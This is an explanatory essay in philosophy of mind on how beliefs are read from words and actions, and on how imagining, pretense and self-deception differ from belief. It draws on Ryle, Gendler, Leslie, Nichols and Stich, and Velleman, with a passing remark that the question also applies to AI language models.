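# Belief, Pretense and Alief: Why It Is Hard to Tell What a Mind Believes When It Acts Against Its Professed Views

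## What a belief is, and how beliefs are read from words and actions

To believe something is to take it to be true. Philosophers use the word for everyday beliefs as well as creeds and considered opinions. A person believes that she has a head and that there is a mug on her desk, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), even when she isn't thinking about either. Other people find out what she believes by asking her and by watching what she does. The two methods usually agree, but sometimes a person sincerely affirms a statement and then hesitates, flinches or chooses as if it were false. Philosophers disagree about what such a person believes. Much of their disagreement is about whether only belief can lead to a sincere statement or guide an action, or whether imagining, make-believe and automatic reactions sometimes can too. The question now arises for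 AI language models as well, because their statements and conduct can also diverge.

### Belief as an attitude to a proposition

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance that someone takes toward a proposition. English reports it with a person, a verb and a that-clause, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life" or "Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years." Someone else might fear that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Ahmed and that person have different attitudes toward the same proposition, so an account of belief has to explain what distinguishes belief from other attitudes.

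On the usual account, a belief does three things. First, it responds to evidence. Someone who looks at a red shirt in good light will normally come to believe that it is red, and if she finds out that it is a white shirt under a red lamp, she will normally stop. H. H. Price, in *The Dispositional Analysis*, one of the Gifford lectures published as *Belief* (1969), gives an example of how quickly this can happen: a motorist on a hot afternoon believes there is a pool of water on the road ahead and a second or two later takes it for a mirage. Second, a belief combines with other beliefs in inference. If someone believes that the shop closes on public holidays and that today is one, she will tend to conclude that the shop is closed. Price insists, in *The Dispositional Analysis: Inference and Assent*, that people draw such conclusions on all sorts of subjects, not just when deciding what to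 do. Third, a belief guides action together with desire. Someone who wants bread and believes that walking to the baker's will get her some will tend to form the intention to walk there, unless she wants something else more.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believing a proposition also tends to make a person assert it when conditions favour sincerity. We rely on this tendency when we ask people what they believe.

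These tendencies all have exceptions. In the *Introduction* to his lectures, Price imagines a man who sincerely believes that the 4.45 from Paddington will leave on time, sincerely wants to catch it, and has the time and money for a taxi, but still arrives five minutes late. Price adds that nobody doubts that all men are mortal, yet many die without making a will.

### The skater on thin ice

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) uses the example of a skater to show how much a single belief involves. The skater believes that the ice is dangerously thin. He tells himself and others so, agrees when they say it, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, pictures possible disasters and warns other skaters. Ryle argues that the belief is a proneness to do and feel all these things, which "hang together on a common propositional hook", meaning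 that the words "thin ice" would appear in a description of each one.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, sorts such tendencies into three kinds, with the belief that there is beer in the fridge as his example. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Some are phenomenal, meaning tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding the fridge empty. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. On his account, no single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

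A missing disposition often isn't evidence that someone lacks a belief. Joe may know that he has beer and still not offer any to a thirsty guest, because he is stingy or has decided to lie about it. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions. He later argued in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that they must have limits, because an observer who may excuse every failure can credit anybody with any belief. He offers no precise rule for where the limits lie and doubts that one exists. If he is right, someone can have many of the skater's tendencies and lack the rest without any excusing condition to explain why. Asking such a person about the ice would reveal different tendencies than watching him skate would.

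### Belief as an event and belief as a tendency

Price's *Introduction* compares Ryle's view of belief with the older view he opposed. On the older view, which Price calls the Occurrence Analysis, believing is a mental event. A person considers a proposition and experiences assenting to it or, in David Hume's version, the idea feels forceful and lively to her. She could notice this happening if she paid attention. On the Dispositional Analysis, believing is a lasting condition, like a distaste for gardening. To say that someone believes a proposition is to say what she would do, say or feel in various circumstances. For example, she would speak up if she heard someone deny it, and she would be surprised to find it false. On this view, we can say that a man is looking anxiously at the clouds at 4.35 p.m., but it makes no sense to say that he is believing at 4.35 p.m. that it will rain.

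The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Price believed for fifty years that Rome was founded in 753 BC and hardly ever thought about it. Defenders of the Occurrence Analysis can say that he had this belief in a secondary sense all along, even while asleep, because he would have experienced assent whenever he considered the question. But they cannot accept that this secondary sense is the only one.

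Later writers keep both notions under separate names. An *occurrent judgment* is a conscious act of affirming a proposition at a particular moment. A *dispositional belief* is a standing tendency to think, feel and act as if the proposition were true. An *avowal* is a sincere statement, aloud or to oneself, of what one believes, and it ordinarily expresses an occurrent judgment.

Whether believing is an inner event or a disposition affects how anyone can know what a person believes, and Price found the consequences "perhaps rather disturbing". If believing is an inner event, the believer can detect it directly. Other people have to infer it from her actions, her remarks or her visible discomfort when someone contradicts her, and the simplest way for them to find out is to ask. If believing is a disposition, she can't detect it directly either. Price compares it to the elasticity of a rubber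 band. We can see the band stretch and spring back once, but calling it elastic means that it would also have done so a minute earlier and would do so at two o'clock tomorrow morning, which we can't see by looking at it. A person would then know her own beliefs by induction, as she knows that her car does forty miles to the gallon. She has more data about herself than her neighbours do, but she can be wrong in the same way.

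### Theories of belief in outline

Present-day theories differ over which of belief's typical causes and effects are essential to it.

According to *dispositional* theories, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act and react as if it were true. Early versions counted only outward behaviour, so they had difficulty accounting for a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong but took care never to show it. Most current versions also count private feelings and silent inner speech.

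*Functionalist* theories say that a belief is whatever state has the right typical causes, such as perception and inference, and the right typical effects, such as action and further inference. *Representational* theories say that someone who believes a proposition has an internal representation of it, perhaps stored in memory, which her mind uses in the way characteristic of belief. Many philosophers hold both views.

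*Interpretationist* theories start from an observer trying to explain someone's behavior. On this view, Heddy believes that a hurricane may be coming if crediting her with that belief and some ordinary desires makes sense of her boarding up the windows, stocking up on provisions and making certain phone calls. Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known interpretationists, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess-playing machine would have beliefs by this standard.

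### The ordinary inference, from words and from actions

In daily life nobody settles these questions before deciding what a friend believes. People reason in two familiar ways. The argument from words goes like this:

1. She sincerely says that P.
2. Sincere statements express what introspection finds.
3. Only beliefs show up to introspection in that way.
4. So she believes that P.

The argument from actions is shorter:

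1. She acts as if P were true.
2. Only beliefs, together with desires, produce such action.
3. So she believes that P.

In both arguments the disputed premise is the one that begins with "only", and neither argument is valid without it. If the premise in the argument from actions were merely that believers in P act as if P, the argument would have the same form as "rain wets the street, the street is wet, so it has rained". That inference is invalid because a street-cleaning truck could also have wet the street. Weakening "only" to "nearly always" would make the conclusion probable, which is good enough for most purposes. But a conflict between someone's words and conduct is a sign that something unusual is going on, so the weakened arguments are least reliable in the cases where people most want to use them.

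Some theories of belief come close to making an "only" premise true by definition. On one recent dispositional view, to believe something is just to be disposed to feel conviction about it, so a person who considers P and finds that she is convinced has very good evidence that she believes P. Schwitzgebel resists this, pointing out that people sometimes feel assent to a sentence they don't properly understand, or assent while deceiving themselves. It isn't quite accurate to say that they believe the sentence in either case.

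The action premise has a similar defence. In *Alief and Belief*, Tamar Szabó Gendler (2007) discusses what David Velleman calls the purely motivational view of belief, on which an attitude counts as a belief if it disposes a person to behave in ways that would satisfy her desires if its content were true. On this view, any state that drives action in this way is a belief, so no other kind of state could do so. Velleman and Gendler both reject the view, and Gendler lists philosophers who hold that imagining, pretense (make-believe) or acceptance (using a proposition as a premise in some context, whether or not one believes it) can also move people to act. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?*, a critique of another of Gendler's proposals, disputes these philosophers' claim. It follows Neil Van Leeuwen in holding that when such states do prompt action, belief is their practical ground. For example,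 an actor draws a rubber sword partly because she believes that she is on a stage.

Price noticed that the phrase "acts as if P were true" can also suggest shamming, as in "he sometimes acts as if he were a lunatic". He told his audience to ignore this suggestion, which is reasonable when defining belief, but an observer who wants to know whether a person believes P or is only pretending cannot ignore it.

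### Several beliefs behind one action

Even if the action premise is true and only beliefs and desires produce action, an action need not reveal which belief helped produce it. Suppose a woman leaves her house on a grey morning with an umbrella. She may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry. She may believe that it will stay fine and want to return the umbrella to the colleague who lent it. Or she may have no view about the weather and want to stop her father worrying. Each explanation accounts for the same act. A neighbour who saw her would naturally assume that she expected rain, but in the second case she believes the opposite.

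A person can also hold a belief without acting in the way we would expect. Someone who is sure it will rain but likes getting wet leaves the umbrella at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Roderick Chisholm's 1957 work the objection that no belief can be defined by outward behaviour alone, because the definition has to mention what else the person believes and wants.

The neighbour can learn more by watching longer. If the woman also brings in the washing and calls off a game of tennis, the story about the borrowed umbrella no longer explains everything she does. But the neighbour is still assuming that she wants dry clothes and would rather not play in the rain. Those assumptions are sensible for most people, and the step from "she took an umbrella" to "she acts as if it will rain" depends on assumptions like them.

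### Lying, doubt and forgetting

Many mismatches between what people say and what they do don't threaten the ordinary inference, because one of its premises plainly fails or because the person held the belief weakly or wasn't thinking of it. The hard ones are *discordant cases*, in which someone sincerely affirms a proposition but reacts or acts as if it were false. Gendler identifies them by ruling out the easier kinds. In one example from her own life, she had left her wallet at home in New Haven and flown to a meeting in Baltimore, where she borrowed cash from a friend. While thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet with her, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

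Gendler was not trying to fool anyone, unlike a card player who deliberately acts against his belief to hide a winning hand. She also rules out self-deception, because self-deceived people avoid admitting the awkward belief, and she was stating hers aloud.

Doubt would be a better explanation, but it doesn't fit Gendler's examples. A person who says "it's not going to rain" and then hesitates over whether to take her umbrella is probably not quite sure. Someone who acts on a doubt is guarding against a small chance, and she is relieved when things turn out well. Gendler was not checking in case the wallet had been in the bag all along. She says that the person in her examples would also bet on the proposition she affirms and reason from it, and that her conduct as a whole fits it.

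Forgetting is harder to exclude. Gendler answers that she was consciously thinking "I left my wallet in New Haven" while her fingers were searching. Her only evidence is her memory of a second or two of distraction, and a sceptic could reply that the thought had slipped away for just that long. Her other examples do not have this weakness. Visitors who hesitate on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon have not forgotten that it will hold them, or they would react much more strongly. Schwitzgebel draws the boundary differently. His examples include a driver who reads that a bridge is closed but sets off toward it on each of the next two mornings, having plainly forgotten, at least for a while.

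Lapses of memory cannot explain the case of Juliet, another of Schwitzgebel's examples. She is a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet she is more surprised by a clever remark when a black student makes it. She may know this about herself and still be unable to stop. The argument from words implies that she believes in equal intelligence, while the argument from actions, applied to her grading and hiring decisions, implies that she believes the opposite. Accepting both arguments means crediting her with contradictory beliefs, so anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject a premise.

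## Imagining and pretending: how they differ from belief and how they move people to act

A child who holds a banana to her ear and says hello to her father acts as if the banana were a telephone. If someone asks her what she is holding, she may well answer "a telephone". She doesn't believe that it is one, and nobody in the debate about pretense thinks she does, although the argument from words and the argument from actions would both imply it. The disagreement is over whether imagining can move a person to act in the way a belief does, or whether some less obvious belief guides the child's pretending.

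To imagine that P, in the sense used here, is to represent P as true without being mistaken if P is false. A pretender imagines in this sense, often acts out what she imagines, and isn't trying to fool anyone.

### Leslie's puzzle about the banana

The psychologist Alan Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending doesn't corrupt what a small child knows. A toddler is still learning what the things around her are, mostly by taking what she sees at face value. If she did the same in play and recorded "this is a telephone" about a banana, her idea of a telephone would stretch to cover bananas. If she pretended that a shell was a cup, her idea of a cup would come to cover shells, and she could never play that game again because she would believe the shell really was a cup. Pretending that an empty cup contained tea would do more damage, since she could no longer infer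 that an empty cup had nothing in it. Leslie called this problem representational abuse. It also threatens a child who only watches someone else pretend. If she saw her mother talking into a banana and took the scene literally, she would form mistaken ideas about bananas or about her mother.

Pretense also differs from error. A man who jumps up because he mistakenly thinks he sees a spider on the table acts as if one were there, but he isn't pretending. A pretender must perceive the situation correctly while she pretends. An observer may not be able to tell whether someone is pretending. A child who pushes a toy car along and makes engine noises may be pretending that it is a real car, or she may simply have learned that this is what people do with toy cars. Leslie therefore counts play as pretense only if the child lets one object stand for another, gives an object a property it lacks (as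 when she washes a clean doll's "dirty" face), or invents an object that isn't there. Most children start doing these things between about 18 and 24 months.

His solution is that the child's mind copies a representation such as "this is a banana" and puts the copy into something like quotation marks. A newspaper that quotes the mayor as saying "the bridge is safe" is not itself claiming that the bridge is safe. Similarly, the child can change the quoted copy to "this banana is a telephone" without changing what she believes about bananas, because the original representation stays intact and keeps its normal function. Leslie calls this decoupling. A complete pretend representation names an agent, a relation of pretending and the quoted content, so a child can use the same format for her own pretending and for her mother's. He modelled it on that-clauses in ordinary language, such as "John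 believes that the cat is white", which can be true whatever colour the cat is.

A child can still draw inferences from quoted contents. If she pretends that a cup contains tea and then upends it over the table, she can infer that the tea has poured out and that the table is wet. But whatever she infers from something in quotation marks must stay in quotation marks, so she pretends that the table is wet without expecting it to feel wet.

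### A separate store for what one pretends

Nichols and Stich offered a more detailed model of how pretense works in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000). They start from a familiar picture of the mind as containing beliefs and desires, drawn as two boxes in a diagram. Putting two states in the same box means only that they have the same sorts of causes and effects, not that they share a place in the brain. Nichols and Stich add a third box, the *Possible World Box*, which represents what the world would be like if some assumption were true. The person need not believe the assumption or want it to be true.

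The model is easiest to follow on a tea party that Leslie staged for two-year-olds and described in 1994. The child "fills" two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter says "Watch this!", turns one cup upside down, shakes it, puts it back, and asks the child to point to the full cup and to the empty cup. In reality both cups have been empty throughout. Asked for the empty one, two-year-olds pointed to the cup that the experimenter had turned over. Applied to this case, the model of Nichols and Stich gives the following explanation:

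1. The child puts a premise into the Possible World Box: we are having a tea party and these cups have tea in them.
2. Her ordinary beliefs go in as well. Without them the premise would lead nowhere, because it doesn't include the information that tea falls out of an upturned cup.
3. One of those beliefs, that the cups are empty, contradicts the premise. A mechanism called the *UpDater* removes it from the Possible World Box and leaves it in place among her beliefs.
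4. She sees the experimenter turn over the green cup, and this goes into the box too.
5. The inference mechanism that she uses for ordinary beliefs now works on the contents of the box. It concludes that the green cup is empty and the other is still full.
6. She forms a real belief with a conditional content: if the cups had had tea in them, the green one would be empty now. Since she wants to play along, she points to the green cup.

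Her answer to the experimenter's question thus describes what is true in the game. She believes that both cups are empty. Because "the other cup is full" never enters her store of beliefs, the game leaves her with no false beliefs about the tea.

The UpDater handles ordinary changes of belief as well as pretense. Nichols and Stich describe how one of them believed that his baby was asleep with her teddy bear beside her, then heard the bear thump on the floor, followed by giggling, and changed several beliefs at once. In pretense, the premise of the game triggers the UpDater as the thump did. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows how a mind picks out the beliefs that new information should change, so their model shows where this step takes place but not how it works.

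Inference cannot supply everything that happens in a game of pretend. Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out various scenes. In a fast-food restaurant, the "cashier" charged $4.85, took a $20 note in play money and used arithmetic to give $15.15 change. The students' "script", their knowledge of how such restaurants work, told them to order before paying and to pay before eating. But nothing in the script or the premise required one diner to be allergic to pepper, which she later said she had made up. In another scene, a customer asked for a sharper knife and the waiter chose to bring a Japanese sword, with which he then accidentally beheaded the customer's companion. Nichols and Stich attribute such inventions to a *Script Elaborator*. Here too, they name a job that some mechanism must do but don't explain how the mechanism does it.

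Everything up to step 5 could take place in the head of someone sitting still. Nichols and Stich explain why pretenders move by appealing to a real desire to behave in a way similar to some character or object in the imagined world. Someone who pretends to be a train believes that a train would go "chugga chugga, choo choo", and wants to behave more or less like one. The imitation is only approximate, as when a student who was pretending to hear a burglar in the basement picked up the telephone and dialled 911, but took care that the call did not go through.

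### What stays in the game and what gets out

Gendler, in *On the relation between pretense and belief* (2003), describes two features of games of pretend. *Quarantining* means that events in the game have effects only in the game, so a child who "spills" pretend tea doesn't expect a wet table. *Mirroring* means that the game otherwise follows what the child believes about the world, so pretend tea spills when real tea would. But Gendler observes that quarantining sometimes fails, and something from the game affects the player outside it.

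Emotions carry over from pretense into real life most easily. Nichols and Stich reproduce a recorded conversation in which Val, aged four years and seven months, proposes pretending that a monster is coming, and Abe, two months older, refuses because it would be too scary. Adults who imagine danger can also feel real fear or something very like it. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment in which men's heart rates rose markedly when they imagined their partner having sex with someone else. They suggest this is likely because the emotional systems respond in the same way to what people imagine and what they believe.

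A frightened player need not have a false belief. Abe can expect the game to scare him without expecting a monster. Pretense would have leaked into belief if, for instance, a woman who had been pretending to hear a burglar now thought it likelier that someone was in the basement. Pretending can also properly lead to true beliefs about the game, such as "I pretended that there was a monster," because people remember what they pretended. Nichols and Stich report an experiment by Gopnik and Slaughter in which every three- and four-year-old could recall an earlier pretense, while most of the three-year-olds could not say what false belief they had held earlier. So an observer cannot tell, just from seeing that a game still affects someone, whether she has come to believe its content.

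### Velleman's argument from the elephant

In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), David Velleman used pretense to argue that belief cannot be defined by the behaviour it produces. His main example is a child who plays at being an elephant and uses a chair as a pail of water. Glüer and Wikforss (2013) report in *Aiming at Truth* that, on his view, the thought "here is a pail of water" moves the child to drink, rather than the thought "here is how to behave as if this chair were a pail". The child imagines that there is a pail and has a make-believe desire to drink, and together these produce drinking movements just as a real belief and desire would.

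He adds other cases. A person mutters replies in an imagined conversation. Freud's patients treat one object as they would, at some level, like to treat another that it stands for. Hume described someone hanging high up in a metal cage who trembles although he knows that it will hold him, and Velleman points out that such a person might also cling to the bars. (Gendler later argued that many of these cases involve alief, an automatic reaction, rather than imagining.)

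Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief* (2009), breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If belief's effects on action do not distinguish it from other attitudes that treat their content as true, then the way it arises and the way the mind regulates it must do so.
2. Imagining has the same motivational role as belief. Both dispose a person to do what would satisfy her desires if the content were true.
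3. So belief's effects on action do not distinguish it from imagining.
4. So its origin and regulation must distinguish it.
5. The best candidate is regulation for truth, meaning that the mechanisms that produce and revise beliefs have the function of making them true.
6. So regulation for truth is essential to belief.

Velleman never states step 1, but his argument depends on it. Most of the essay defends step 2. He uses "acceptance" for any attitude of regarding a proposition as true, so *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman 2005) treats believing, assuming and imagining as three ways of accepting something. Acceptance in this sense covers more than using a proposition as a premise.

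Velleman claims that imaginings and beliefs have the same underlying disposition to produce behaviour, though he accepts that imaginings produce less of it. Most daydreams lead to no action because, he argues, something usually blocks them. The child also knows that the pail is a chair, and people learn as they grow up to hold back from acting on unrealistic thoughts. Several philosophers have agreed at least that imagining can sometimes motivate action in the way belief does, and *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) lists Currie and Ravenscroft, Gendler, Doggett and Egan, Van Leeuwen and Ichino alongside Velleman.

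### What moves the child who plays an elephant

If Nichols and Stich's model is right, step 2 is false. On their account, the child has a true belief about what she would do if she were an elephant with a pail of water in front of her, and a real desire to behave that way. Her imagining supplies the belief but never guides her movements directly.

Velleman thinks this makes the child too much like an adult carrying out a plan. In his view, she imagines weighing a ton and having floppy ears, and then finds out what she is inclined to do, rather than working out what elephants do and copying it. The result may look nothing like an elephant, but that doesn't make the game worse. Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan argue similarly that someone can play at being a cat without any particular beliefs about how cats behave, and that explanations like Nichols and Stich's miss how children lose themselves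 in a game.

This reply is weaker than it looks. In the model, the child's conditional beliefs come from the world she has imagined, so they need not be true of real elephants, and she need not consult them consciously. The model also explains the behaviour of the student who dialled 911. She wanted to behave somewhat as a frightened householder would, but she also wanted the police to stay away. Velleman can answer that her knowledge that there was no burglar restrained her imagining, so the example doesn't refute him, but his explanation is no simpler than the model's.

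Van Leeuwen raises a more serious difficulty. He imagines that he is a student whose professor has given him a bad grade, and he pretends to shoot the professor, using a pen as a gun. On the conditional-belief account, he must believe that if a professor gave him a bad grade, he would, or might, shoot the professor, but he has never believed this. Nichols and Stich can reply that the pretender is imitating a character in the imagined world, whose violence may be an invention like the waiter's sword. But then the belief is something like "if a student shot his professor over a grade, he would shoot him". That only repeats what the pretender is already imagining, and it is hard to see what the belief adds to the explanation.

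The account also has trouble explaining how spectators recognise pretense. Friedman and Leslie (2007) object that accounts of this type turn the young child into "a behaviorist about pretense", who recognises it only as a kind of acting as if something were so. The man who jumps at a non-existent spider also acts as if there were one, so a child who could see only the as-if behaviour could not tell his mistake from a game.

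Peter Langland-Hassan goes further than Nichols and Stich and does without a separate attitude of imagining. He accepts that people imagine things, but holds that doing so takes nothing beyond beliefs and desires. Chasid (2025) illustrates the proposal with Mary, who is reading a novel in which Bernie Sanders is president. When she imagines that Sanders is president, her imagining is just a judgment that he is president according to the novel. In a different context, her imagining might be a desire that he be elected. Langland-Hassan can use Nichols and Stich's conditional beliefs to support his view. If these beliefs, with a suitable desire, already explain what pretenders do, the Possible World Box looks redundant. Chasid knows of nobody else who has defended such a reduction in print.

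The tea party shows how hard it would be to settle this by observation. According to Nichols and Stich, the child first holds "the green cup is empty" in a separate store and then forms the belief that the cup would be empty if there had been tea. On a theory without the separate store, she reasons directly to the conditional belief. On both accounts, she points to the same cup for the same immediate reason.

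All these theories count against inferring beliefs directly from actions. Velleman rejects the premise that only beliefs and desires produce action. Nichols and Stich can accept it, as can Langland-Hassan, but they explain the child's drinking movements by a belief about what would happen if the chair were a pail. Like the woman who carries an umbrella because she wants to return it, the child acts partly because of a belief, but not the one the action suggests.

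### How much of belief's work imagining can do

Van Leeuwen agrees with Velleman that imagining moves people directly, but he thinks Velleman's argument fails because "motivational role" can mean two things. In the thin sense, which he calls "vanilla", an attitude has the motivational role of belief if it leads people to do what would satisfy their desires if its content were true. In the comprehensive sense, an attitude's motivational role includes all its characteristic effects on behaviour.

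In the comprehensive sense, step 2 is plainly false. Van Leeuwen describes Josh, who learns that his late uncle has left him one of two houses, a large one by the sea or a small one inland in an area full of rats. Whichever house Josh gets, he vividly imagines having got the other. If he believes he has the beach house and imagines the rats, he looks for deals on surfboards. If he believes he has the inland house and imagines the ocean view, he looks for an exterminator. José Eduardo Porcher adopts the distinction in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* and uses the example of a lottery. Someone daydreaming about winning a hundred million dollars may browse property websites for pleasure, but someone who believes she has won may put down a deposit and quit her job. In Glüer and Wikforss's example, a person who imagines being an eagle and wants to fly does not jump off a cliff.

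If step 2 is read in the thin sense, it is true of some imaginings, including the elephant game. But step 3 no longer follows, because two attitudes can share one kind of effect and differ in many others. Porcher uses this point to argue against Gendler's theory of self-deception, which relies on Velleman here.

Velleman could naturally reply that the disposition is blocked, and that Josh's imaginings would move him just as his beliefs do if his knowledge of the facts did not stop them. Glüer and Wikforss answer that the presence of this knowledge is no accident. A person who knows that something is a chair normally cannot believe that it is a pail, but she can easily imagine that it is, and to imagine it in play she ordinarily has to know that it isn't. Because knowledge that restrains action nearly always accompanies imagining, imagining does not dispose people to act in the way belief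 does. Glüer and Wikforss also doubt that children have to learn this restraint. Citing developmental research, they date the first pretending to around fifteen months, a little earlier than Leslie did, and children of that age who use pieces of cloth as pillows already show that they know what the cloth is.

Van Leeuwen's own proposal is that belief determines when imagining can guide action. As a boy he played at heroes and monsters with a friend, Chris, in a muddy field. Chris called out that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to free himself by magic. When Chris said that he was *really* stuck, Van Leeuwen forgot the monsters and went to pull his boot out. Even during the game, his belief that the mud was real had kept him out of the worst of it. His belief that they were playing let him stab at imaginary monsters, which he would not have done in church. They resumed the game only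 once he believed that Chris was free and they could carry on. In his terms, belief is the *practical ground* of imagining: beliefs can guide action in any setting, they represent which setting the person is in, and they contribute to her choice to act on what she imagines.

He also argues that imagining could hardly guide action without belief. Imagining guides action in some settings and not in others, so something in the person has to register which setting she is in. If another imagining did this, it would also depend on the setting, and a further state would have to register the setting for it. The series has to end in a state that works in every setting, and he concludes that this state is belief. Lucy O'Brien had reached a similar view in 2005 by considering bodily movement. A child who plays an elephant must know which body is her own and how to move it, so imagining's power to produce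 action has to "piggy-back" on belief's.

This is convincing for deliberate games, but less so for the man in the cage, who doesn't think he is playing anything. Van Leeuwen suggests that the man clings to the bars by reflex, because he can see the ground far below. Van Leeuwen also limits his claim to choices. A person may be unable to stop imagining a tiger in her room, he says, but acting like a tiger hunter is up to her. These restrictions protect the thesis by excluding cases in which people react against their better knowledge, which are the cases that make beliefs hard to attribute. He says he is unsure about some of them. He interviewed a woman with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who had felt compelled to say prayers in sequences of five to keep her family from accidents, although she said she knew the accidents would not happen. In his view, her obsessive thoughts functioned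 more like beliefs than imaginings usually do, but not entirely like them. He also notes in passing that Gendler's aliefs would represent a person's setting too. If so, the series could end in something other than a belief.

### Whether regulation for truth must define belief

According to Step 1, belief can be distinguished from imagining only by its effects on action or by its origin and regulation. Glüer and Wikforss point out that this leaves out theoretical reasoning, the use of one belief to reach another. A person who believes there is a pail of water in front of her expects to find something wet and thirst-quenching in it, but the child who imagines that the chair is a pail of water does not expect this of the chair.

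In Nichols and Stich's account, the same inference mechanism works on both beliefs and imaginings, so the child at the tea party does reason from her pretend premise, and reasons well. But conclusions she draws from her beliefs become new beliefs, which she can use for any purpose, while conclusions she draws in the game stay in the game unless she turns them into beliefs about what would follow if the premise were true. With this correction, the objection to step 1 stands, because someone could accept everything Velleman says about action and still distinguish belief from imagining by its effects on other beliefs.

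Velleman describes beliefs as "reality-tested" thoughts, which we tend to revise or discard if they aren't true and which interact with one another largely apart from imaginings. Glüer and Wikforss reply that this description already distinguishes belief by what it does, so he doesn't need to add what its mechanisms are *for*. The addition also creates problems. Donald Davidson's "swampman" is a creature that behaves exactly as a person does but has no history. Nothing selected its cognitive mechanisms for tracking the truth, so on Velleman's theory it has no beliefs, however sensibly it responds to evidence. Biased beliefs are a more everyday problem. Velleman says they arise when something diverts a truth-seeking mechanism from its goal. Glüer and Wikforss suspect that some wishful beliefs come from mechanisms that protect the believer and have little to do with truth, and Velleman would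 have to say that these are not beliefs.

Both sides can agree that belief and imagining respond differently to the facts. Once the child knows that the chair is a chair, she cannot keep believing that it is a pail, but she can keep imagining that it is. An observer who wants to know which she is doing will therefore learn more from how she responds when someone points out the truth than from watching her go through the motions of drinking again.

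### The child and the empty box

In 1991 the psychologist Paul Harris and colleagues found that young children who agreed that a box was empty, and then imagined a creature inside it, treated the box warily. Their behavior resembles that of Hume's man in the cage, who trembles though he knows he is safe, more than that of children at a pretend tea party.

The children may have remained sure that the box was empty but been frightened by the imagined creature anyway, as the monster game would have frightened Abe. In that case, imagining the creature made them cautious without changing what they believed. Or they may have become less sure. A child who has just pictured a monster in a box may begin to wonder whether there could be one. She would then be acting on a doubt, and her words and conduct would not conflict.

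A child who agrees that the box is empty may still have doubts, because her answer shows only what she thought when someone asked her, and she may think differently a minute later, alone with the box. Her behaviour then would be better evidence. If she lifts the lid, she is probably checking, and people check when they are unsure. It would also help to have her imagine something harmless, such as a rabbit. Fear could explain little of her behaviour in that case, so if she still looked inside, doubt would be the likelier explanation. If she imagines a monster and keeps away from the box, the cause could be fear, doubt or both, since fear may itself make a child less certain.

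Doubt is a more plausible explanation for the wariness of small children than for that of Gendler's visitors on the glass walkway. A small child may be unsure whether monsters exist or whether imagining one could make it real. The children's wariness is good evidence that imagining something can change how people behave afterwards, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without changing what they believe.

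## Self-deception as a kind of pretense

In "Self-Deception as Pretense" (2007), Tamar Gendler argued that adults who deceive themselves are pretending, like children playing at tea parties, but that the adults, unlike the children, may mistake their pretense for belief. If she is right, a person can sincerely say something, feel sure of it and act on it without believing it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), self-deceived people seem to acquire or keep a false belief because of some motive or emotion, despite evidence against it. They may also behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. In an example from *Is Self-Deception Pretense?*, an oncologist ignores the obvious symptoms of his own cancer and deflects his family's attempts to discuss it. But he also drafts a will and writes letters to distant friends that hint at farewell.

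### The puzzle of deceiving oneself

Someone who deceives a friend by lying believes that a statement is false and intentionally gets the friend to believe that it is true. If self-deception works in the same way, one person is both deceiver and victim. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) describes two puzzles that this raises. The *static* puzzle is about the person's state of mind, since she would believe P as deceiver and not-P as victim, which many philosophers think is impossible. The *dynamic* puzzle is about how she gets into that state, since she would have to trick herself while knowing exactly what the trick was.

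Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers have contradictory beliefs. He distinguished believing P and believing not-P from believing the single proposition "P and not-P", and argued that a mind can hold both beliefs if something keeps them apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* quotes his comparison of such a mind to a brain with a "perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy". David Pears went further and proposed that part of the mind acts like a second person who wants the rest to hold the false belief. Gendler objected that if this part believes something distressing, it gains little by persuading another part of the opposite.

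Robert Audi and Georges Rey denied that self-deceived people have the comforting belief. On their view, a husband who is self-deceived about his wife's affair tends to say sincerely that she is faithful, but he doesn't believe it. This avoids attributing contradictory beliefs to him but doesn't explain why he also acts on what he says.

### What Gendler proposes

Gendler limits her thesis to what she calls the cleanest and most interesting cases of self-deception. If P is the unwelcome truth, a person who is self-deceived about not-P fits this description:

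1. She pretends that not-P, in the sense of making believe, imagining or fantasizing.
2. Often she believes P and does not believe not-P.
3. Her pretense largely plays the role that belief normally plays, both in "introspective vivacity" and in motivating action in a wide range of circumstances.

Introspective vivacity, or vividness, is how strongly a proposition strikes someone as true when she attends to her own thoughts. The words "often" and "largely" allow for self-deceivers who don't secretly believe the truth, and for things that belief does but pretense doesn't.

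The proposal solves the static puzzle, because a person can believe P and imagine not-P without contradicting herself. It also makes the dynamic puzzle easier, since people can intentionally pretend something they know is false.

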